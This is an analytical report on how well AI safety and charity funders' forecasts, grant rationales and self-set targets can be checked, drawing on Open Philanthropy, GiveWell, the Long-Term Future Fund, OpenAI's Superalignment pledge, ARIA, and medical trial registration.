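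These comparisons are weak. The volunteers and the Metaculus users could change their forecasts as news came in, and their scores are averages over the whole time each question was open. Grant investigators gave only one number, at the start. But they chose their own questions and knew the grantees. A fair test would give the investigators and the other forecasters the same grant questions on the same day.

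### Forecasts with distant deadlines

Prieto found no clear relationship between accuracy and the time until the deadline, though one would expect events further away to be harder to predict. Of the forecasts, 49% were for two years ahead or less, and only 13% were for four years ahead or more.

The most likely explanation is that investigators choose which questions to answer. They may forecast five years ahead only when the event seems fairly predictable, but forecast almost anything six months ahead. Evidence from other forecasting projects fits this explanation. In the Good Judgment Project, where the organisers set the questions, forecasts with more distant deadlines were less accurate. On PredictionBook, a website where users pick their own questions, forecasts with distant deadlines scored better than those with near ones. On Metaculus, where most questions come from members of the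 community, accuracy fell with longer deadlines, but less than in the Good Judgment Project.

Prieto also suggests that calendar time may be the wrong measure of how hard a forecast is. Whether a study will find an effect is as hard to predict when the study takes one year as when it takes three.

The long-range scores also come from a small, early part of the log, when staff were still experimenting. Open Philanthropy started recording forecasts in early 2016, so any forecast that looked four or more years ahead and had come due by March 2022 must date from the first two years or so. These scores give an AI safety funder little reason to trust a five-year forecast as much as a one-year forecast, especially if someone other than the forecaster picks the question.

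### GiveWell's 198 forecasts

Until 2023, GiveWell checked its forecasts one at a time. It then gathered them into a database and found 660 that staff had made about grants between 2021 and 2023. Staff had resolved 198 (30%) of these.

GiveWell describes its score as reasonable but gives no number, only a calibration chart. Events that staff gave less than a 50% chance happened slightly more often than forecast, and events they gave more than a 50% chance happened slightly less often. For example, forecasts between 10% and 20% averaged 17%, but 25% of those events happened. The review doesn't include the number of forecasts in that range. If there were 20, the average across ten ranges, then five events happened when staff expected three or four, so the difference could easily be luck.

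GiveWell says its forecasts were too pessimistic about unlikely events and too optimistic about likely ones, which means its probabilities were too extreme. Open Philanthropy's figures suggest the same. GiveWell's results don't fit general optimism, which would have made events happen less often than forecast at both ends of the scale. Open Philanthropy's log shows little sign of general optimism either. Judging by the number of forecasts in each range, the average probability there must have been between 45% and 55%, and 51% of the events happened. Prieto couldn't test for optimism directly, because only 2% of the forecasts were about something bad happening.

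GiveWell and its grantees were often too optimistic about timelines. If a project does everything it promised but six months late, every forecast whose deadline it missed is still scored as false. The Center for Human-Compatible AI seems to have reached its spending target about a year late, which would have lowered the forecaster's score in the same way. A funder could find out whether it misjudged the work or only the schedule by writing two forecasts, one for the planned date and one for a year later.

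Some forecasts about GiveWell's own analyses, like the one about its water chlorination grant, also went unscored because GiveWell hadn't finished the analyses in time. Sometimes a grant's activities had run late, so there was too little new data. At other times, staff hadn't thought carefully about when an update would make sense. GiveWell can still check these forecasts once the analyses are done, but the answers will be for a later date than the forecasts specified.

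### Who settles the forecasts

At Open Philanthropy, the person who made a forecast usually also judged whether it came true. Nobody has published a check of how generous these judgements were, but one can calculate how much generosity would account for the funder's advantage over guessing. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if it is marked true and 0.49 if a stricter judge marks it false. If stricter judges reversed about 60 such forecasts, or one in twelve of the total, the overall score would rise from 0.217 to 0.25, the score for guessing 50% every time. That would be a lot of bias in one direction, but many of the events were defined vaguely enough to allow some. A second person could measure the bias by judging a random sample again without seeing the probabilities.

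GiveWell's review doesn't explain who judged whether its forecasts came true, but outsiders can check some of the public ones, unlike most of Open Philanthropy's.

An independent judge can still reach the wrong answer if the evidence comes from the grantee. GiveWell's water chlorination programme, for example, installs chlorine dispensers near water sources. *Looking Back to Give Better* (GiveWell, 2026) reports that the grantee's routine monitoring showed far more people using the chlorine than independent checks did. GiveWell now thinks that about a third as many people used the chlorine as it first estimated. An honest judge who relied on the grantee's figures could therefore have marked a forecast about chlorine use as true when it was false.

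### Forecasts without a score

The same programme shows how unscored forecasts can make a funder look better. The 2024 review didn't count GiveWell's 60% forecast about the programme's cost-effectiveness because the analysis wasn't ready. The programme turned out to be substantially less cost-effective than expected, so the forecast would probably have counted as a miss.

Missing scores could also make a funder look worse. At Open Philanthropy, many overdue forecasts were left unscored until their grants came up for renewal. Those grants may have been going better than average. If so, their forecasts of success would have come true more often than the ones in the table, although including them wouldn't necessarily improve the Brier score. Prieto warns that the scored forecasts aren't a random sample but doesn't guess at the direction of the bias.

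The funder's advantage over guessing would disappear if the 487 overdue forecasts had an average Brier score of about 0.30. A forecaster would get that score by giving a 70% chance to each of a set of events, of which slightly less than half happened. That would be much worse than the scored forecasts, but it isn't absurd for projects that are running late.

Another 57 forecasts in the log had no end date, so they can never be marked false, because the event might still happen. Staff were adding dates in 2022. There are few such forecasts, but scoring only the ones that come true would improve the scores of forecasts above 50% and worsen the scores of those below it.

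This kind of check is impossible with GiveWell's review because it doesn't report how many of the 462 unsettled forecasts were overdue and how many had not yet reached their dates.

### Easy and unimportant questions

Prieto warns that investigators might choose events that are easy to predict. If they did, they rarely chose ones with nearly certain outcomes. Only 52 of the 743 scored forecasts were in the lowest or highest range, and more than half were between 40% and 70%. Forecasting many near-certainties would have given investigators a much better Brier score.

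However, someone who wants a good calibration chart can choose events that feel like coin flips and forecast 50% for each. In the 2022 talk, Prieto admitted to being "very scared" of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less useful once people aim for it.

Investigators might also choose unimportant questions. A reader on the forum suggested that people feel more comfortable forecasting minor parts of a project, because being wrong about them matters less. If so, the accuracy figures wouldn't apply to the questions on which the grant depends. Prieto worried that a mistake loses the same number of points whatever the question, so investigators have no reason to think harder about the important ones. Neither review rates the importance of the questions it covers, so the published figures can't show whether forecasts were less accurate on important questions.

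Prieto also cautions that the findings in the 2022 review are exploratory. The hypotheses were formed after the data had been examined, so the explanations for low resolution and for the result on distant deadlines still need to be tested on later forecasts.

### Newer figures and AI safety grants

Neither funder seems to have published scores for those later forecasts. In a 2024 announcement, Open Philanthropy promised only to "occasionally publish insights" from its internal processes, and gave the 2022 review as an example. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, closed its Forecasting Fund, which paid for forecasting work by others, on 30 March 2026. Its page about the fund includes no figures for the accuracy of its own grantmakers' forecasts.

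GiveWell planned to repeat its analysis at the end of 2024 and every year after that, but no repeat seems to be public. GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025* (2026) covers money raised, money granted, operations and donors, and has no section on forecasts. The 2024 review starts with forecasts from 2021, so it leaves out the organisation's earliest ones. GiveWell (2017) was already recording probabilities but was still deciding how often to revisit them.

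Neither funder has published accuracy figures for AI safety grants. Open Philanthropy could have, since its log already generated a calibration chart for each team. The closest figure it published is that 75% of its focus areas with at least $10 million in grants had a Brier score below 0.25. The other quarter therefore did no better than guessing 50% every time, but the review doesn't name those areas, so readers can't tell whether AI safety was one of them.

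*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) examined AI forecasts that Open Philanthropy had commissioned from Metaculus in 2019. Members of the public were forecasting technical progress, so their accuracy doesn't show whether a grantmaker can tell which safety team will deliver.

If Coefficient Giving published a score for its AI safety team, readers would also need to know the number of forecasts. Individual scores in the 2022 log varied so much that a team with 60 scored forecasts could land about 0.05 above or below its true average by chance. A team as good as the funder's overall average could therefore score from about 0.17 to 0.27, which could be better or worse than guessing. Measuring an advantage as small as the one in the 2022 review with any confidence would take several hundred scored forecasts.

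## What can be judged later when an AI safety grant came with reasons but no probabilities?

No one has published accuracy figures for AI safety grants, so outsiders who want to check how well funders chose them have to rely on the reasons the funders gave. Those reasons can be long and candid. The Long-Term Future Fund wrote thousands of words about a single round of grants in 2019, and Open Philanthropy wrote at length about its early grants to OpenAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). But neither funder published a probability with these grants, although Open Philanthropy did so for its grant to the Center for Human-Compatible AI.

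### Better than whose expectations?

The Long-Term Future Fund started in 2017 and came to specialise in small grants to individuals and new projects. Nuño Sempere's *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021) covers what became of 23 grants from the fund's November 2018 and April 2019 rounds. Sempere quickly searched for each grantee on Google and on two forums popular in the field, and mostly didn't contact the grantees. Sempere left out five more grants, worth $195,000, because of a possible conflict of interest. The results aren't only about AI safety, since the two rounds also funded projects such as forecasting platforms and a community centre in Moscow.

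| Outcome | Grants | Money | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 | 22% |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 | 18% |
| Not as successful as hoped for | 3 | $80,000 | 10% |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 | 14% |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 | 36% |

Eleven of the 23 grants (48%) did at least as well as expected. If the six with very little information had also done so, the figure would be 74%. Sempere at first took a lack of information as a sign of failure, but after following up on some of these grants, found that a few had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find.

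Sempere found the success rate disappointing but thought it might mean that the fund was taking the right amount of risk. The table can't show which reaction is correct because it doesn't include the success rate the managers expected. If they expected 80% of these grants to succeed, they were badly overconfident, but if they expected 30%, they were too pessimistic and could perhaps have made riskier grants.

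One of the grants rated "more successful than expected" was $39,000 to Robert Miles for videos about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. When the fund made the grant, videos on his channel averaged about 20,000 views. The nine he made over the next two years averaged 107,000.

That is impressive growth, but the 20,000 is a past figure for the channel, and nobody had written down what they expected to happen next. The manager who recommended the grant was "pretty confident" in it and praised Miles as the first skilled person in the field to make videos full-time, but set no target for views or the number of videos. A manager who had hoped for a video a month would have been disappointed by nine. Sempere had to decide what would have been expected after seeing the results, so hindsight bias may have led to some surprises being classified "as expected".

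Views weren't the purpose of the grant either. Sempere notes that the important outcomes are people becoming researchers or donors, or broader changes in society, and that it is still uncertain whether the videos lead to these.

Kocherga, the Moscow community centre, received $50,000 and a rating of "as successful as expected". Its application had asked for help with expenses until it could support itself, which is close to a success criterion. Kocherga met it. According to its organiser, the grant kept the centre open until 2020, after which it became financially independent and moved its events online. But Sempere based the rating on the case for Kocherga's impact, which looked much the same as it had three years earlier. Miles was rated against his past performance and Kocherga against the original argument for funding it, so the two ratings mean slightly different things.

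### What the fund's write-ups preserved

The write-ups are still useful for judging the managers' thinking. One manager funded a doctoral student who was trying to limit the side effects of AI systems' actions. The manager thought this line of research was very unlikely to make much progress on the central problems of alignment, but made the grant because of the way the student worked. The manager wouldn't be shown wrong if the research led nowhere, and if it succeeded, the grant would look good for a reason the manager had rejected.

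Managers also compared their confidence in different grants. The manager who was "pretty confident" about Miles felt least sure about a small grant for someone to study AI before starting a doctorate. With enough such comparisons, a reviewer could check whether the grants managers felt surer about turned out better, even without probabilities. Outsiders can't do this with Sempere's ratings, because Sempere published only two of the individual evaluations, to avoid hurting people who had taken sensible risks that didn't work out.

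The write-ups are also biased, because the manager most excited about a grant usually wrote about it. They don't show what the less enthusiastic managers expected.

For many later grants, the fund didn't publish its reasons either. It made 34 grants in 2020 and 263 in the year to March 2023, and its chair stopped requiring public write-ups because the managers were overwhelmed with applications. When stepping down in 2023, the chair listed some grants as "great", including the support for Miles. Because that list was made afterwards, it doesn't show whether the managers could have picked out those grants in advance.

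The fund closed in 2026 without scoring its more than 820 grants, which were worth just under $35 million. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, a departing manager explains why the team is leaving and how it will spend the last $3.7 million or so, but doesn't assess past grants. The manager says the fund's track record mostly reflects particular people's judgement, and that a new team should therefore build a reputation under a new name. If individual judgement matters that much, donors would benefit from knowing whose was good, but the fund never published the information they would need to find out.

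Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, plans to publish quarterly reports that include impact assessments. It expects most grants to achieve little and a few big successes to make up for the rest. Almost any set of results would fit that expectation unless the fund also says how many big successes it expects, by when, and how it will recognise one.

### The $30 million grant to OpenAI

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy (2017) announced a three-year, $30 million grant to OpenAI, then a non-profit research lab. Holden Karnofsky, the funder's executive director, would join OpenAI's board, where he and another member would oversee its safety and governance work. The funder expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than from the money.

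The funder planned to ask later whether the partnership had changed what OpenAI did or what the funder thought, whether OpenAI was still one of the few leading research groups, and how well the two organisations agreed about the risks of AI. After three years, it would consider renewing the grant if OpenAI seemed to be a significant positive force for reducing those risks "and/or" if the funder's involvement was helping OpenAI become one.

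The only question an outsider can easily answer is whether OpenAI is still a leading group, and it is. The partnership test is too easy to pass, since three years on a lab's board would change almost anyone's thinking. The renewal test is also too easy, because its conditions are joined by "or". OpenAI could have passed while doing more harm than good, as long as the funder believed it was helping OpenAI improve.

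One reason for the grant's size is close to a forecast. The funder thought it "fairly likely" that OpenAI would be extraordinarily important if AI transformed the world within about 20 years. OpenAI's later rise makes this look like good judgement, but "fairly likely" is too vague to show how good. If the forecast came true, its Brier score would be about 0.02 with "fairly likely" read as 85%, but about 0.20 with it read as 55%, which is not much better than the 0.25 for a 50% forecast.

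OpenAI's success also worries critics of the grant, who argue that the money helped speed up AI and left less time to prepare for it. Karnofsky later said in an interview that faster progress is bad, all else being equal, but that OpenAI had also done good things and set important precedents.

In an online discussion, someone who had looked through messages from the time and talked to Karnofsky argued that the $30 million grant to OpenAI hadn't sped up AI, because without it OpenAI would most likely have raised money from investors a little sooner. A critic replied that research is partly luck, and compared it to paying $1 million per draw from an urn in which 1% of the balls are winners. In that example, $30 million buys a 26% chance of at least one winner if OpenAI has no other money, but adds only about one percentage point if it already has $300 million. Much of the disagreement is therefore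 about how easily OpenAI could have found money elsewhere. The defender pointed out that its original backers had pledged up to $1 billion.

People also disagree about what the board seat achieved. The same defender said Karnofsky had made room for safety and governance concerns and pressed OpenAI's other leaders to spend time on them. Another commenter remembered one of the funder's staff saying that the seat had led to good changes she couldn't describe for legal reasons. Others think the seat was the most valuable part of the deal and that the funder did too little to keep it. Karnofsky left the board after his wife, Daniela Amodei, helped found Anthropic, a competitor. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, also joined the board, but left in 2023 after a failed attempt to remove OpenAI's chief executive.

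Forecasts could have settled some of these disputes. The ones in this table are invented.

| Dispute | Possible forecast in March 2017 | Would it settle the dispute? |
|---|---|---|
| Did the funder expect to keep a voice on the board? | 50% that a current or former member of its staff is on the board in March 2024 | Yes. Board membership is public. |
| Did it foresee that OpenAI would seek profits? | 20% that OpenAI sets up a for-profit company by March 2020 | Yes. OpenAI did so in 2019. |
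| Did the seat change OpenAI's decisions? | 60% that another board member, asked in confidence in March 2020, names two decisions it changed | Partly. The funder could publish the score without naming the decisions, but the board member might be wrong about what would have happened otherwise. |
| Did the $30 million speed up AI? | None | No. Nobody can observe OpenAI without the grant. |
| Was the influence worth any speed-up? | None | No. People could agree on all the facts and still weigh them differently. |

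The forecast about profits would have been especially useful, because none of the funder's three questions was about whether OpenAI would remain a non-profit. Staff may have discussed this privately, but the published reasons don't show whether they thought a change was unlikely, thought it didn't matter or never considered it.

The published reasons are incomplete in other ways too. OpenAI's staff reviewed them before publication, which may have discouraged frank doubts about OpenAI. The funder also wrote that it would be "prohibitively difficult" to explain its full thinking on the size of the grant.

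The grant write-up did disclose that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to the funder and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Some critics have since called for outsiders to re-examine the decision, citing these relationships as a conflict of interest that a log of probabilities wouldn't have revealed.

### A "strong chance" of renewing MIRI

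MIRI does mathematical research on how to make advanced AI safe. In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave it $500,000 despite "strong reservations" about that research. The funder had considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, but after a long review it concluded that MIRI had made limited progress on its main research agenda, and that the agenda had little potential to reduce risk compared with other work.

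The funder saw "a strong chance" of renewing the grant the next year, and MIRI (2016) repeated the phrase in its announcement to supporters. A donor deciding whether MIRI still needed help might have acted differently if told 60% rather than 95%.

The funder also planned a deeper reassessment after two years. To renew at that point, it would probably need at least one of three things: a stronger case that the research was relevant, impressive results from MIRI's newer work on machine learning, or new positive impact of some other kind. The last option is so broad that almost any functioning organisation could probably claim to meet it.

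In October 2017 the funder renewed the grant for $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year. The renewal had been given a "strong chance", but that phrase didn't indicate that the annual amount would be two and a half times as large. A forecast such as "10% that we give MIRI at least $1 million a year by the end of 2017" would have recorded how surprising the increase was.

Open Philanthropy's write-up of the renewal, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, attributes the decision largely to one very positive review of MIRI's work on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or disproved. The reviewer was interested in AI safety and had an outstanding reputation with at least one of the funder's close advisers and with machine learning researchers in general. The funder had never before found anyone comparable who was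 so excited about MIRI's research. It had also made more AI safety grants by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like a special endorsement.

A reader can use the earlier conditions to question this decision. The funder had asked for a stronger case that the research was relevant, but the review seems to have reassured it mainly about technical quality, and most of its advisers' opinions still left it sceptical of the research's value. The funder also didn't say how many people it had asked. If 12 reviewers each had a 10% chance of being very positive whatever the work's quality, there is about a 72% chance that at least one would be. Few people would fit the funder's description of this reviewer, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but the funder published that description only after it had the review. Its reasoning would be much easier to trust if it had written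 in 2016 that praise from such a person would justify a larger grant.

After the 2016 grant, two outsiders bet $1,000 at even odds on whether the funder's next review would be more favourable about MIRI's research. A critic of MIRI bet Carl Shulman that it wouldn't. The critic later conceded, and Shulman had the money sent to MIRI.

The 2016 write-up did include numbers for another expectation, which was that MIRI would raise between $1.6 million and $2 million that year without the funder's help. This was MIRI's own estimate. Four days before the end of its main fundraiser, MIRI had raised only about $1.02 million from other sources. Some money was still to come, but because the estimate was a range, the shortfall was visible within months. It raised the possibility that other donors were giving less because of the grant or the criticism published with it.

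### A prediction that fits both answers

During its 2016 review, Open Philanthropy had outside academics and its own technical advisers assess some of MIRI's papers. MIRI predicted beforehand that the reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much more discussion than there was time for. According to Open Philanthropy, MIRI thought this was likely whether or not it had made substantial progress. Most of the reviewers were unimpressed.

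This result says little about whether MIRI had made progress. The reason is clearest in terms of odds:

odds of progress after the reviews = odds before × (chance of these reviews if there was progress ÷ chance of these reviews if there wasn't)

Suppose reviewers were 80% likely to be unimpressed whether or not MIRI had made progress. The fraction is then 80 ÷ 80, or 1, so someone who gave MIRI a 50% chance of having made progress should still give it 50% after reading the reviews. Praise would also leave the estimate at 50%, because the fraction would be 20 ÷ 20.

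MIRI's claim still allows for reviewers being more likely to praise the work if it made real progress, though. If reviewers were 80% likely to be unimpressed by real progress and 95% likely to be unimpressed without it, a lukewarm review would lower the estimated chance of progress from 50% to about 46%, while an enthusiastic one would raise it to 80%. This could justify the weight that the funder gave to one enthusiastic reviewer in 2017. But MIRI's supporters can't dismiss the bad reviews as meaningless and treat the good one as strong evidence unless they explain why progress makes praise more likely.

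The critic who later lost the bet thought the simplest explanation for the reviews was that MIRI's research wasn't very good. One of the funder's programme officers had spent about 100 hours trying to understand it, and the critic found it hard to imagine a fairer hearing. The success of MIRI's prediction is no reason to reject this explanation, because the prediction would have come true whether or not the research was good.

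The prediction did test how well MIRI understood its reviewers, and it included numbers for that purpose. Before sending out the papers, programme officer Nick Beckstead asked MIRI how likely reviewers were to find each one "good," "bad" or "meh," and which results the funder should treat as informative. Soares, then MIRI's executive director, published his answers in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (2016).

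| Paper | Chance of "good" from outside reviewers | What they wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL | 10% | The only reviewer called the results an important milestone |
| Inductive Coherence | 20% | One liked the general area but not the problems chosen, and the other was "not extremely impressed" |
| Asymptotic Convergence | 8% | One found problems in the proofs, and the other thought the paper added very little |
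| Optimal Predictors | 25% | Unpublished, but the funder called the paper's reviews "very mixed" |

Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) includes the favourable review of the first paper. If that review counts as "good" and the four outside reviews of the next two papers don't, Soares's forecasts have a Brier score of 0.18. Nearly all the error comes from the first paper, which he had given a lower chance of a "good" review than *Inductive Coherence*. Five reviews are too few to judge him by, and the labels are rough because the reviewers didn't choose between "good," "bad" and "meh" themselves.

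Some predictions that Soares made in words are harder to score. He said he would be "quite surprised" if anyone said that the result in *Asymptotic Convergence* was incorrect. One reviewer wrote that the proofs didn't establish the result, but suspected that MIRI could fix them with considerable effort. Soares agreed that the proof was "a bit lax", and a colleague posted clarifications. How to score the prediction depends on whether a flawed proof counts as an incorrect result.

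The numbers also caused a misunderstanding. Soares later explained that he had given some papers a low chance because he thought they were weak evidence of MIRI's technical ability. He believed the funder's staff had thought he was discounting only the outside reviews, not those by their own advisers. They gave the advisers' reviews a lot of weight, which surprised MIRI. A sentence explaining what the 8% implied for the grant decision might have prevented this.

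### Reasons that a forecast can't score

The funder had several reasons for the 2016 grant, and a forecast about MIRI's research would have tested only some of them. The funder hoped that the research would prove more valuable than it looked and that the money might bring more people into the field, and later events could prove those hopes wrong. But the grant was also partly compensation for the time MIRI's staff had spent on the review, and partly recognition for drawing attention early on to the problem of giving AI systems the right values. MIRI had already done both, so nothing it did afterwards could make them bad reasons for the grant. Scoring the grant only on later research would therefore assess only part of the funder's reasoning.

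The reasons also show what the funder changed its mind about. The 2017 write-up shows that the funder more than doubled its annual support for MIRI while still doubting the value of the research, because it had become more confident that the work had some chance of being extremely valuable. Without those reasons, the entry "MIRI grant renewed: true" would look like a vindication of the research, especially since the funder gave MIRI another $2.65 million in 2019 and $7.7 million in 2020.

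## Do success criteria and predictions that a project sets for itself hold it to account?

The people who run a project can also publish a target, a deadline or a predicted result before the work begins. Medicine has the most experience with this, because laws and journals in many countries require researchers to register clinical trials in a public database before starting them. The medical evidence gives some idea of which commitments researchers keep and what happens when nobody checks, though none of it concerns AI safety.

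### Naming the outcome before a medical trial

A trial of a heart drug can measure many things, such as deaths, heart attacks, blood pressure and artery width. If the researchers pick the most flattering measure afterwards, a useless drug can look good. If a trial has 12 unrelated measures, each with a 2.5% chance of showing a significant benefit by luck, the chance that at least one does is about 26%. Registries therefore ask researchers to name a primary outcome, the main measure by which they will judge the treatment. A success criterion serves much the same purpose for a grant.

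Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published later, 2 (8%) did. Researchers had registered all of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, before publishing the results.

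Some direct evidence suggests that freedom to choose the outcome had helped the earlier trials look successful. Twelve of the later trials found a benefit on a heart-related measure other than their primary outcome. If their researchers could have presented that measure as the primary outcome, about half of the later trials would have looked successful, close to the earlier rate. And 23% of the earlier papers didn't specify a primary outcome.

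Even so, Kaplan and Irvin write that their study can't show that registration caused the drop. Registration began for all the trials at about the same time, so anything else that changed around 2000 could have caused it. Ordinary heart care had improved, which left new treatments less room to help, and the Institute had become more involved in designing the trials.

Going by the paper's list of trials, about half of the earlier ones judged the treatment by a bodily measurement such as blood pressure or artery width, compared with 4 of the 25 later ones. This change doesn't explain the drop in the share of trials finding a benefit, because the share also fell among trials that counted deaths or illnesses. Of those, 7 of the 14 earlier ones found a benefit, compared with 1 of the 21 later ones.

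If registration was responsible, researchers in the later trials were reporting failures that earlier researchers could have hidden, not doing worse research. An AI safety funder whose success rate falls after it starts recording criteria should consider the same explanation before concluding that its grantees have got worse.

### Plans that nobody checks

Registering outcomes in advance doesn't stop researchers from later reporting different ones without saying so. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015 against the protocol or registry entry from before each trial began. It found undeclared differences in 58 (87%).

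That figure overstates the problem, because one missing minor outcome was enough to put a trial on the list. More seriously, 13 trials (19%) did not report a primary outcome that they had named in advance. The papers also added an average of five new outcomes each without saying they were new. Goldacre and colleagues cite a review of earlier studies in which switching favoured statistically significant results in about half of the trials, so some of the switching is probably due to carelessness.

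The project counted a changed outcome as correctly reported if the paper declared the change, without judging the reason for it. Many of the researchers could therefore have avoided a bad mark by adding a sentence to declare the change.

Goldacre and colleagues wrote to the journals about all 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter they received, although all five journals had endorsed the reporting guidelines that the papers broke. The *New England Journal* replied that it uses its own judgement about which outcomes to report. This is partly defensible, since its papers correctly reported 96% of the primary outcomes named in advance. But readers can't tell whether an editor's judgement was sound if the paper doesn't mention the change.

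Psychologists adopted a similar practice, called preregistration, in which they post their hypotheses, sample size and planned analysis before collecting data. In *Comparing dream to reality*, Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021) checked 27 studies from papers that had received the journal *Psychological Science*'s preregistration badge. Two studies followed their plans in every respect the team checked. One departed from its plan and its paper fully disclosed this, while the other 24 each had at least one departure that their papers didn't fully disclose.

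Some departures from the plans were harmless. In one study, researchers planned to test 80 children, tested 81 by mistake, and disclosed the error. Other departures could have affected the conclusions. Researchers made undisclosed changes to the rules for excluding participants in 12 studies and to the analysis in 13. The journal awarded the badge for having a plan, and nobody reviewed the plans, so a researcher could earn it without following the plan.

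### What makes a plan binding

A plan needs a public date so that its authors can't rewrite it once they know the result. Claesen and colleagues excluded 4 of the 38 plans they found because they couldn't confidently identify the final version. An AI safety team that edits its goals in a shared document as the work goes on will have the same problem.

The plan also has to name the outcome precisely. Claesen and colleagues excluded another seven plans because they lacked basic details, such as the sample size or the analysis. Nobody could have caught those researchers departing from their plans, so they were less accountable than they would have been with a good plan.

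Finally, someone has to compare the plan with the result. In the medical trials, the dates and named outcomes were already public, so anyone could have found the discrepancies, but the journals' editors and reviewers mostly hadn't. The work is tedious, taking between one and seven hours per trial, and Goldacre and colleagues had little power to make anyone correct the record afterwards. A funder has more power, because it can make the comparison a condition of renewing a grant.

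Some journals review a study's plan before the study begins, then guarantee to publish the paper whatever the results. This removes much of the temptation to hide a failure. A funder could similarly promise that a clearly reported failure won't by itself count against the team's next application.

### OpenAI's four-year goal

AI safety has no registry like the ones in medicine, but some organisations have published their own targets. In July 2023 OpenAI started a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) sets a goal of solving the core technical challenges in four years and promises the effort 20% of the computing power OpenAI had already secured.

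According to a footnote, a solution would include evidence and arguments that convince the machine learning and safety community that the problem has been solved. This is a better criterion than many, because OpenAI can't meet it just by being satisfied with its own work. But the footnote doesn't specify who represents the community or how many of its members have to agree. Safety researchers often disagree, so in 2027 both OpenAI and its critics could find some who supported their view.

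Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, gave more detail that month in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). He said that after two years the team should have a good idea of which techniques to use, and that after three it should have mostly finished building an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person.

Leike also named acceptable reasons for changing the plan. If AI progress slowed, there might be no model good enough to do the research, but the problem would also be less urgent. If progress sped up, the team might not have four years. These exceptions are sensible, though together they come close to the problem with MIRI's prediction about its reviewers, which fitted both answers. The goal is still not empty, because Leike said that if AI developed roughly as expected and the team fell short, it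 would have to tell the public that it had failed.

The team didn't last long enough for that, because OpenAI disbanded it in May 2024, after ten months, when Sutskever and Leike resigned. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reported, citing about six people familiar with the team's work, that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that executives had routinely turned down its requests for extra chips. The sources were anonymous, and OpenAI didn't respond to the story, but Leike had already written publicly that the team was sometimes "struggling for compute."

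It is hard to say exactly when OpenAI broke the promise, because nobody had defined it. One of Kahn's sources said the team was never told which of several readings was right:

| Possible reading of "20% over four years" | What the team should have had in its first year |
|---|---|
| 20% each year | 20% |
| 5% each year | 5% |
| Very little for three years, then most of it in the fourth | 1% or 2% |

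Under the last interpretation, a team that received 1% was on schedule. OpenAI could also argue that the pledge covered more than one team, since its announcement said many teams would contribute to solving the problem. It would have been much easier to check a promise such as "by July 2024 the Superalignment team will have used 5% of the chip-hours we had secured by July 2023, and an outside auditor will publish the figure."

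The published number did have some effect, because it let a journalist ask whether OpenAI had kept its word. Without it, a complaint about computing power would have been an ordinary budget dispute that few outsiders cared about. The question embarrassed the company, but it came too late to get the team its computing power.

The four-year goal isn't due until July 2027. OpenAI set it for the whole company, so disbanding the team doesn't settle whether the company will meet it. However, neither of the reasons Leike gave for changing the plan seems to explain why the team ended. OpenAI's leaders responded to his resignation by emphasising testing of the models under development, and they didn't argue that AI progress had made the goal unnecessary or impossible.

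### How ARIA changed its programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, has changed its targets more openly. It backed Safeguarded AI, a programme to develop mathematical guarantees that AI systems will behave safely, with £59 million. Dalrymple (2024) set out the original plan in *Safeguarded AI*. One group of teams would build tools for describing real-world systems and checking proofs about them, a second would train AI to use the tools, and a third would apply the results to something valuable, such as an electricity grid.

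The plan had some good criteria. By the end of the programme, ARIA wanted to show AI outperforming existing operations in at least one narrow field, on both performance and robustness. Teams in the third group would also build the tests for the second group, so the people training the AI wouldn't be judging their own work. Other criteria were looser. ARIA would judge the theorists largely by how much they built on each other's research, which a group could do while making no progress on safety.

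In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the main funding round for the second group shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), programme director David Dalrymple explains that general-purpose AI had improved faster than he expected and would probably soon have the capabilities the specialised team was meant to develop. He also already thought it more likely than not that no applicant would be selected. ARIA's call for proposals asked applicants to suggest their own technical milestones, so the round ended before anyone had agreed on them.

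ARIA then cancelled the next round of applications to physical systems and moved its focus to cybersecurity. Its programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, says that AI progress had falsified the hypothesis that high-risk AI "might not be made openly available." Funders rarely admit so plainly that an assumption was wrong, but "might not" is too vague to show how much of the original plan depended on that assumption.

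Nora Ammann took over as director, and a new plan followed in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann explains that £18 million meant for training specialised AI went to the tools instead. She says a second reason for the change was that timely international agreement to use the programme's approach had become less likely.

| | Original plan | Plan of May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the programme should show | AI that beats existing operations on performance and robustness in at least one field | "Credible proof points" on systems that matter |
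| Potential value of an application | Billions of pounds in total | Hundreds of millions of pounds a year |
| First field | To be chosen, with grids and supply chains among the examples | Cybersecurity |
| Training specialised AI | One of three planned demonstrations | Dropped |

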